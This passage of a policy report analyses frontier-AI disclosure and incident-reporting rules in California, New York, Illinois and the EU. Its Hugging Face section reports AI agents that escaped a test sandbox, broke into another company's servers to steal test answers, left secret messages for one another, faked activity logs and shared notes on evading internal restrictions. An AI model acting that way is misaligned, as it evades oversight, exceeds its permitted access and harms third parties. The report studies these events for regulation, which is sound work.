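If open models soon match closed ones, restricting a closed model can only delay the spread of its abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber abilities alone. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind.

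The choice of test explains some of the variation. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Amazon's results fit this pattern. Ergo beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the public coding test DeepSWE, 74.2% to 71.3%, but lost by 20 points on coding tasks that Amazon kept out of training.

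In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testers to attack, and that neither completed the hardest one. An open-weight model thus roughly matched the restricted one about five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after Anthropic announced the Mythos Preview.

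The partners used that time to find thousands of flaws, and Kimi's users can't exploit the repaired ones on updated machines. By June, however, verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The delay was useful, but too short for the work it was meant to allow. A similar delay would probably help less against biological weapons, because societies can't fix weaknesses in people's immune systems in seven months.

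A company deciding whether to publish weights also has to consider the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to that from models already available. By the time Amazon released Ergo, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported. Keeping Ergo closed would have delayed attackers very little, whereas Moonshot's release in November made a new level of cyber ability available to them.

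## What developers must publish

Outsiders depend on what a developer tells them to judge whether its choice of release was sound. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same requirements, which start in 2027 and 2028. The EU makes developers publish a summary of their training data but leaves most information about risk in confidential documents.

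### The choices in a disclosure rule

A rule might require developers to publish the results of their misuse tests, or only to state that they ran them. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model gives useful help with a difficult step in making a toxin, and that its safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts to get that help. Publishing this result would let outsiders argue that one in ten is too many, which they could not do if the developer said only that it had tested for chemical risks.

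The rule also has to specify who receives the information. In a commentary on California's AI laws, Georgetown's Massive Data Institute notes that developers can disclose to users, regulators or both. A regulator can receive details that are too dangerous to publish, but the public then has to trust that the regulator has read them and would act on them. Publication lets researchers, journalists and rival companies look for mistakes, but it also gives attackers the same information.

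If a developer publishes its report a month before launch, outsiders can object while the developer can still change its plans, though the report may have to describe an unfinished model. A report published on launch day helps customers decide whether to use the model but comes too late to influence the release.

A rule can also prescribe the document's format. Fixed headings let readers compare companies and notice missing answers. Free text suits an unusual model better but makes it easier to hide an unfavorable result deep in a long document. In either format, readers have little reason to believe the document unless the developer faces consequences for lying in it. The rule must also settle who decides what is too sensitive to publish. In all three states and the EU, the developer makes that decision at first.

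### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

California's choices come largely from the policy report by Bommasani and colleagues. The report set out eight principles and found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development, according to *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models* (Swift, 2025).

The argument for trusting companies is that they have most of the technical expertise, and that methods of testing and protecting models change too fast for a legislature to prescribe. The state therefore lets companies design their own risk management, and in return they must disclose their evidence so that others can check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to carry out such laws, says the disclosures should also give lawmakers evidence for later rules, in addition to holding companies to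 account. This would ease the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late.

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, amended the bill to add disclosure duties that drew on these recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The final law's publication rules help build trust more than they help readers verify developers' claims, because the published documents don't show whether the tests happened as described.

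### What SB 53 requires

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website, "clearly and conspicuously". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
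3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
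9. governing itself so that all of this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The law lists the subjects that the framework must cover, and the developer decides what to say about each. On the fifth subject, for example, a developer could write that it brings in outside testers when it thinks they would help. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this item as a policy commitment in the company's own words, not a duty to have an audit. The framework is legally binding because the same sentence of the law also requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" whatever it has published.

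The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a safeguard requirement on 1 March, release a model on 10 March, and disclose and justify the change on 31 March. For three weeks after launch, the public would be comparing the model with a framework that no longer applied. The rule still improves on voluntary practice, in which some companies weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

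Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items describes the model's dangers, but large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken under their frameworks. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the law.

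These eleven items don't include the amount of computation used in training, so readers can't confirm from the report that a model is above the threshold, or learn why a company published no report for another model.

The required assessments cover only catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. One exclusion in that definition resembles a test of marginal risk, because it lets a developer disregard information that the public can already get elsewhere in much the same form. But the other source must be "other than a foundation model" (the law's term for a general-purpose model). A developer can't discount dangerous advice because a competitor's chatbot would also give it, so the baseline for this exclusion does not rise with each model release.

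### Truth and redaction

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover a chief executive's interview or a blog post, because it isn't limited to the required documents. It also appears to cover exaggeration, such as overstating a model's danger to attract attention.

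A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. It needs both, so an honest belief based on an obviously careless test would not be enough. The ban probably doesn't cover silence, except where leaving something out makes a statement misleading. It doesn't cover false claims about other harms, such as everyday fraud, although consumer protection law may apply to them.

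The developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand, but an investigator could later compare the redacted version with the original.

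The rule on redactions may have limited effect on risk assessments, because the law requires developers to publish only summaries of them. A developer can leave a result out of a summary without marking or justifying the omission. The rule is most useful for the framework, which the developer must publish as a whole.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one. The new article's publication duties copy California's almost word for word.

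New York's law differs from California's mainly in its instructions for the framework. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California's law uses the word "approaches". Gluck thinks the different verb may have no legal effect, though it might be a modest signal that New York expects developers to describe what they do in practice. The words "in detail" look more important, because they give the state a basis for objecting to a framework that mentions every subject without explaining any of them.

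New York will also publish a list of the large developers registered with the state, so a reader can check whether a company accepts that the law covers it. Illinois will do the same, but California has no register.

Illinois's law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, uses the same verb as California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. The annual audits also start then, and large developers must publish summaries of their findings. The transparency report has no later start date, so it seems to be due from 1 January 2027. During 2027, then, Illinois will require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, since the same companies already need a framework for California.

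| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Transparency report duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, on the text of the law |
| Account of the ten subjects | How the developer "approaches" them | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Form of the risk summaries | Free | Free | Machine-readable |
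| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |

The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed calls for the summaries to be in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about models more easily. A researcher could then collect the summaries automatically and follow a company's results from one model to the next. But the law doesn't define the format or list the fields a file should contain. If one company reports a refusal rate and another describes its red-team exercise in a paragraph, software can read both files but not compare them. California doesn't prescribe a template either, although SB 53's findings call for "standardized" reporting.

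### The public part of the EU rules

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train it. The rule covers open-source models and models far below the systemic-risk tier. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

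The European Commission supplied a template for the training data summary in July 2025. The provider names the large public datasets it used and says whether it licensed data, collected data from its users or generated data with other models. For text and images gathered from the web, it lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took, with a lower requirement for small companies. A provider that collected material from two million domains would list 200,000, so a newspaper could look for its own site. The provider also describes its measures to remove illegal content. A biosecurity researcher would learn little from the summary about whether the provider filtered out dangerous biology.

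The Act does not oblige providers to publish their risk assessments. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agree to publish summaries of their framework and their Model Reports, but only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report should describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

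A company also doesn't have to publish a summary of a model's report if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks the company has already assessed in full. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either. The Code sets no launch-day deadline for any of these summaries. The condition of necessity could justify publishing a great deal, because outside experts can't help assess a risk they don't know about. But a reluctant company could equally argue that giving the AI Office a full report makes publication unnecessary.

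### One release, two readers

Halden, a hypothetical Californian company with $2 billion in revenue, launches a model on 2 March 2027. Halden used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model, sells access worldwide and has signed the Code of Practice. Its testers found that the model can provide the help with a toxin described earlier, and that the safeguards stop nine in ten attempts to get that help. An outside laboratory spent two weeks testing the safeguards.

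| Information | Guaranteed to a Californian on launch day | Guaranteed to an EU citizen on launch day |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The whole document, apart from redactions | Nothing; a summary may appear, with no fixed date |
| Basic facts about the model | The seven listed in SB 53 | Nothing; technical documentation goes to businesses that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office |
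| Risk assessments and results | A summary | Nothing; a summary may appear, with no fixed date |
| Role of outside evaluators | A summary of how far they took part | Nothing specific |
| Training data | Documentation that an older state law requires for generative AI | A summary in the Commission's template |

Neither the Californian nor the EU citizen can see the full test results, the Model Report that goes to the AI Office or Halden's assessments of the risk from using the model internally. If Halden's revenue were $300 million, the Californian would also lose access to the framework and every summary of risk, but what the EU citizen can see would not change.

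In practice, Californians and Europeans can read what developers publish under each other's laws. Halden has little reason to hide its California report from people in Berlin or Paris, and a Californian novelist can search the EU's list of domains for a site that carries pirated copies of her books.

It is less certain whether either reader would learn about the toxin. Halden has to summarise the "results" of its assessments, but the statute doesn't say how specific the summary must be. Halden might write that chemical risk was acceptable once its safeguards were in place and that an outside laboratory took part. It might instead report the failure rate of one in ten and the two weeks of testing. Both versions appear to cover the required headings, although a court might find the first misleading if Halden's own staff considered the failure rate alarming.

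### Attackers and trade secrets

Most of what a reader needs to judge a safeguard is of little use in defeating it, which partly answers the objection that publication helps attackers. Halden can report how often its testers got past the safeguards without printing the prompts they used, and it can mention a toxin without saying which step the model helped with. Attackers can still use published failure rates to look for the model with the weakest protection. If Halden hosts its own model, it can repair a serious weakness before describing it in public. It can't do this once it has released the weights, so a specific disclosure may remain useful to attackers for years.

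The objection about trade secrets is weaker against the American laws. They don't require developers to publish a model's design, training methods or source code, and customers could discover most of the seven basic facts by using the product. A new testing method or an unreleased safeguard might be commercially valuable, but the redaction rules protect it. The greater danger is that a company will call an embarrassing result a trade secret. Redactions must be "necessary", but outsiders can't tell whether one was when they see only a blank space and a general reason. In the EU, the list of domains reveals more about how a developer built its model, which is why the template requires less detail about licensed data than about data taken from the open web.

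### The incentive to say little

The most damaging objection is that the laws punish a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that every model will get at least 200 hours of outside red-teaming, but a model gets only 150. The developer has broken its framework and could be fined. A second developer that promises "appropriate" outside testing and buys 20 hours has probably complied.

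Because the framework has legal force, a company's lawyers may advise it to take numbers out, or to put ambitious goals in a separate document that has no legal force, as some companies already do. The requirement to justify material changes discourages a company from deleting a promise later, but it also gives the company another reason not to make the promise. The laws also don't set a minimum amount of testing.

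How detailed the frameworks should be is therefore one of the main decisions left to the people who carry out the law. Ziosi and colleagues count it among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Their report has unusually close links to the people who will make that choice and the companies that must follow it. By its publication in November 2026, one of its writers had joined the state agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI.

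A detailed framework lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with what it published, and it gives officials the evidence the law is meant to produce. But it can tie the company to a test that has gone out of date, and the few sentences that matter are harder to find in a very long document.

Much of this conflict disappears if the framework and the transparency report serve different purposes. The framework could leave the methods open, and the report could describe precisely what the company did for one model: which tests it ran, how many hours outside testers had, the worst result, and what it could not test. Those facts describe the past, so they can't go out of date, and publishing them doesn't commit the company to doing the same for its next model. California's law permits such a report but does not clearly require one.

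### Who uses the documents

Specialists read the documents that developers publish, though few customers will study a system card before using a chatbot. Stelling and colleagues needed published frameworks to score 12 companies, and critics could show what OpenAI had changed in its Preparedness Framework because both versions were public. These examples don't show that a bad review has ever made a company change a release.

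Employees may be the most important readers of what a company publishes. If its framework promises a test, an employee who knows the company skipped it can point to a specific breach of the law. Without that published promise, the employee has little to act on beyond a private feeling that skipping the test was wrong. Future lawmakers are another audience. For them, one report with little detail matters less than whether dozens of reports over several years contain comparable facts.

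In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey makes a general case for these laws, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a persuasive reason for leaving the choice of tests and safeguards open, but a weaker one for leaving the contents of a report so open, because a duty to state how long outsiders tested a model would work as well in 2030 as today.

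Georgetown's Massive Data Institute wants disclosure laws like California's to be a beginning "rather than a ceiling". It sees the state's preference for disclosure partly as a retreat from stricter regulation. California's annual review covers only the law's definitions, so the state has no routine procedure for improving its publication rules. Illinois's emergency management agency, by contrast, must report every year from January 2029 and include any changes to the Act that it recommends.

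## What developers must report to regulators, including incidents

Regulators receive information that developers don't publish. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office a detailed account of each model's risks. In California, companies send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Both jurisdictions also require developers to report serious incidents, but California's requirement did not cover a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

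### Why some reports are confidential

Confidential reporting keeps dangerous details from attackers. It may also let a developer's staff write more frankly, because rivals and plaintiffs could quote a public admission that a filter is weak. A regulator that receives reports from several companies can also notice a weakness they all share.

Confidential reports are useful only if the regulator has staff who can understand them. In a 2025 statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, the experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay enough to attract leading specialists. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could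 pass the EU's compute threshold within a few years.

### The EU Code before a launch

The safety chapter's process starts with the notification the AI Act itself requires when a model passes, or is going to pass, the EU's compute threshold. The company has four weeks from that notification to approve its safety framework, and must do so at least two weeks before launch. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and say which safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This forecast could give officials months to prepare, but California does not require one.

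At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and record any cases where it did not follow the framework. The company does not have to send this review to the AI Office with the framework, but it must be able to show on request how it has followed the Code.

Every signatory must then carry out a risk assessment that considers the Code's four named risks: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, drawing on a broad list that includes threats to privacy, democratic processes and public mental health. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a single word such as "moderate", so companies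 don't have to put numbers on risks they can't measure well.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities or attackers get around its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The American state laws contain no such rule, although a developer that writes one into its framework has to follow it. As with voluntary frameworks, the weakness is that the company decides what "acceptable" means, but under the Code it must justify that choice to an official who can ask questions.

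### The Model Report

The Model Report gives the AI Office the evidence for the company's decision to release the model. The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that argument. It must include all test results relevant to the risks, compare the model's risks with and without its safeguards, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

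For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five random samples of what the model received and what it produced. Because the samples are random, the company can't send only favorable ones. But five may be too few to reveal a problem. If one answer in ten is dangerous, five random answers will include no dangerous ones 59% of the time (0.9^5). With 30 samples, that chance falls to about 4%. The rule therefore works best if the AI Office uses its power to ask for more samples.

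The company must send the report to the AI Office by launch day, but does not have to wait for approval. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report, including detailed test results, up to 15 business days (three weeks) after the model's release. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks from AI.

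Halden, the hypothetical company from the previous section, launches its model on 2 March 2027. If this is its first model in the systemic-risk tier, and it notifies the Commission on 4 January, the latest dates are:

| Date in 2027 | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Halden has approved its framework |
| 8 February | The AI Office has the unredacted framework |
| 2 March | The AI Office has the Model Report, or an interim version |
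| 23 March | The AI Office has the full report, if it accepted a delay |
| 2 September | Halden has sent an updated report, if the model is still among its most capable |

Halden must update the report before the next six-monthly update is due if something seriously undermines its case for release, such as an incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or the discovery that a test was flawed. If Halden's own change to the model undermines the case this seriously, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. The six-monthly update has exceptions, such as when the model has not changed or when Halden will replace it with a more capable one within a month.

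The Model Report is much more informative than the transparency report that Halden publishes in California, because Halden has to show the AI Office how often its safeguards failed, how it ran the tests and why it released the model despite those failures.

### The documentation form, and who has signed

The Code's transparency chapter contains a different document, the Model Documentation Form, which applies to all general-purpose models, including those far below the systemic-risk tier. The developer uses it to record details such as the model's design, size, licence, training data, and the computation and energy used to train it. Businesses that build on the model receive part of this information, and the AI Office can request the rest. The form helps a hospital software company, for example, understand what it is buying, but it does not cover whether the model could help someone make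 a weapon.

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Act applies whether or not a company signs the Code. Any provider in the systemic-risk tier must test its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Signatories can use the Code to show that they do these things, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether they follow it.

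Meta has to show by other means that it meets the same duties. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which a company compares its own measures with those in the Code. It also warns companies that have not signed the Code to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. If a signatory and Meta each reported a serious cyber intrusion after eight days, the signatory would have missed the Code's five-day deadline, while Meta could argue that eight days was not an undue delay. Meta has more freedom but can't be sure that its argument would succeed, and either company could be fined for breaching the Act.

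### California's summaries of internal use

The Model Report is due when a company puts a model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

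An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Senator Scott Wiener told a legislative hearing that companies would instead send them confidentially to the office, according to a CalMatters transcript. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. There is a good case for confidentiality, because the reports concern models that outsiders haven't seen and may describe weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed.

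The law requires developers to send the office a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that makes no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to send. It also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to review the summaries. A company could therefore comply by sending two reassuring pages a quarter that nobody with technical training reads.

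### What counts as an incident, and who must hear of it

Companies use regular reports to tell regulators what they expected to happen, and are supposed to file incident reports quickly when something goes wrong. New York's and Illinois's laws define a critical safety incident almost as California's does, but set a shorter deadline for reporting one. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS.

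| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California, imminent danger | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
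| Illinois | Critical safety incident | The state's emergency management agency | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days after awareness |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days after awareness |
| EU Code | A person's death | The same | 10 days after awareness |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The same | 15 days after awareness |

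The EU deadlines apply if the company's model directly or indirectly led to the harm, or if the company has reasonable grounds to suspect that it did, so the company can't wait until it has proved the cause. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay it.

A California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Later additions are optional. In the EU, the first report must also describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. The EU's reports take longer to complete than California's, but regulators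 of other companies can learn more from them.

In both California and the EU, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns of it. How well the reporting duty works therefore depends on how well developers monitor their models. A developer with poor monitoring may learn of an incident weeks late, and its deadline then starts weeks late too.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

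In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work. Agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment through a software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and another, previously unknown flaw.

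The agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test. About 700 took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a later state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, data or applications.

OpenAI didn't notice that its agents had escaped. According to a letter from 15 state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), the company identified its own models as the source of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

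On 10 August California legislators held a hearing on the attack. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office, which receives these reports, had thus concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one, even though the company had lost control of its models and they had attacked another company.

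### Why the event fell below the threshold

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses, and an event needs to satisfy only one.

**Access to the weights.** This clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. The agents were looking for test answers, and nobody has reported an injury, so the clause would not apply even if they had copied a frontier model's weights.

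The agents' conduct closely matches the clause on **harm from a catastrophic risk**. The statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the harm must also amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and access to five datasets falls far short of that.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control clause again requires death or bodily injury, so a model can escape and attack a dozen companies without triggering it.

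The last clause applies, even if nobody is injured, when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The state's conclusion on this clause is open to dispute. According to Mission Local, an independent report by the nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so there is a good argument that the exception for tests doesn't apply. A lawyer for the company could reply that a test of complex attacks, run without the usual filters, encourages a model to hide what it did.

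The final condition is the hardest to apply because the statute does not say how to measure an increase in catastrophic risk or what to compare it with. OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers shows little about a model's potential to kill people. A critic could answer that agents able to escape, coordinate and hide could have attacked a hospital network in much the same way. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its August report on the attack, so the state may have had little evidence about deception when it reached its view.

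The developer first decides whether an event must be reported, and a vague condition makes it easy to decide that it need not be. The state could look at the event in August only because it was already public.

### What other rules would have required

A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and their 72-hour deadlines apply only to events that meet a definition much like California's.

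The EU Code gives a different result because it requires a report of a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI must have known by 21 July that its models were involved, so a first report would have been due by 26 July at the latest. The chapter covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before launch, so the duty probably applied even though one of the models was unreleased. Any report OpenAI sent would be confidential, so Europeans can't tell whether the system worked.

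In California the public depended on OpenAI's own announcement to learn of the escape. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, and that none of these events triggered the state's law. OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works well enough, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack and told the FBI, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. A company faces no such pressure when no outsider notices an escape.

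On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of them. If the figures are right, about two-thirds had stayed private. The figures do not show how serious those incidents were, and some may have been trivial.

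The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full set of incidents from the state and answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive, and told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

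The lawsuit is based on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state had to open an investigation and serve a subpoena to ask about events that developers would have had to report within 15 days under a broader reporting duty.

### The attempts to close the gap

The 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. They came from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, none of which has a frontier AI law like California's. They relied on consumer-protection and privacy statutes, and their account of the attack came from press reports and what the two companies had published. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including anything about earlier intrusions, and demanded that it protect employees who report wrongdoing.

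The letter also lists warning signs from before the attack. One agent had left notes explaining how others could free themselves from OpenAI's internal restrictions, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. California's quarterly summaries could have alerted the state to such signs, but only if OpenAI had treated the signs as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing whether its models could carry out advanced attacks until it showed that it could run the tests safely. A long halt would have left OpenAI without tests it needs to find out how dangerous a model is. Weeks later, it used similar tests to establish that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold.

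On 21 August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, becoming the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. According to Constantin, it wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

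This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" means the state wouldn't have to wait for anyone to be hurt. The change in the definition matters more than the extension to models under test, because SB 53's incident clauses already apply to unreleased models and the state's form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The July attack fell outside most of the existing definition because of the requirement for death, injury or enormous damage.

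The wording of OpenAI's proposed amendment is still narrow. It might not cover an agent that escapes a test and roams the internet without breaking into anything, or one that sabotages OpenAI's own research systems, because no third party is involved. Some of the 80 incidents in the complaint could therefore go unreported.

Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of the narrower SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). On incident reporting, the text of SB 1047 largely supports him. It would have required developers to report an incident to the attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Qualifying incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could still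 have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of critical harm, but it couldn't have avoided reporting it on the grounds that no one was injured. California could adopt SB 1047's definition of an incident without its audits or heavier liability.

A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would make a similar change. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it would require developers to report within 72 hours when any of four triggers is met, three of which don't require any harm to have occurred.

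The main objection to a lower threshold is that the state could receive more reports than it can use. Ziosi and colleagues note that the state would have to sort the reports, but they also argue that it must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The numbers so far do not look overwhelming. If ten companies each reported 80 incidents a year, the Office of Emergency Services would receive about 15 a week. A small team could read those, provided it included people who could tell a harmless glitch from a warning sign of something worse.

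The state also doesn't need every report equally quickly. It could require prompt notice when a model breaks into someone else's system or hurts anyone, and let developers list lesser losses of control in the summaries of internal use they already send every three months. The EU Code treats near misses roughly this way. A near miss has no deadline of its own, but a company may have to update its Model Report because of one, and any patterns connected to a serious incident belong in the report on that incident.

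## How much developers disclose in practice

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, reports in a published system card that its safeguards stop nine in ten attempts to get help with a toxin. Anyone can check that the card exists, and a specialist can judge whether it is informative, for example whether it gives the number of attempts. But only someone who can see the test records or repeat the tests can find out whether the nine-in-ten figure is correct.

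Researchers who score companies on transparency work mostly from what the companies publish. They are good at noticing missing documents, less good at judging how informative a document is, and rarely able to tell whether its claims are true. A single score can combine all three judgments.

### What companies publish and what they leave out

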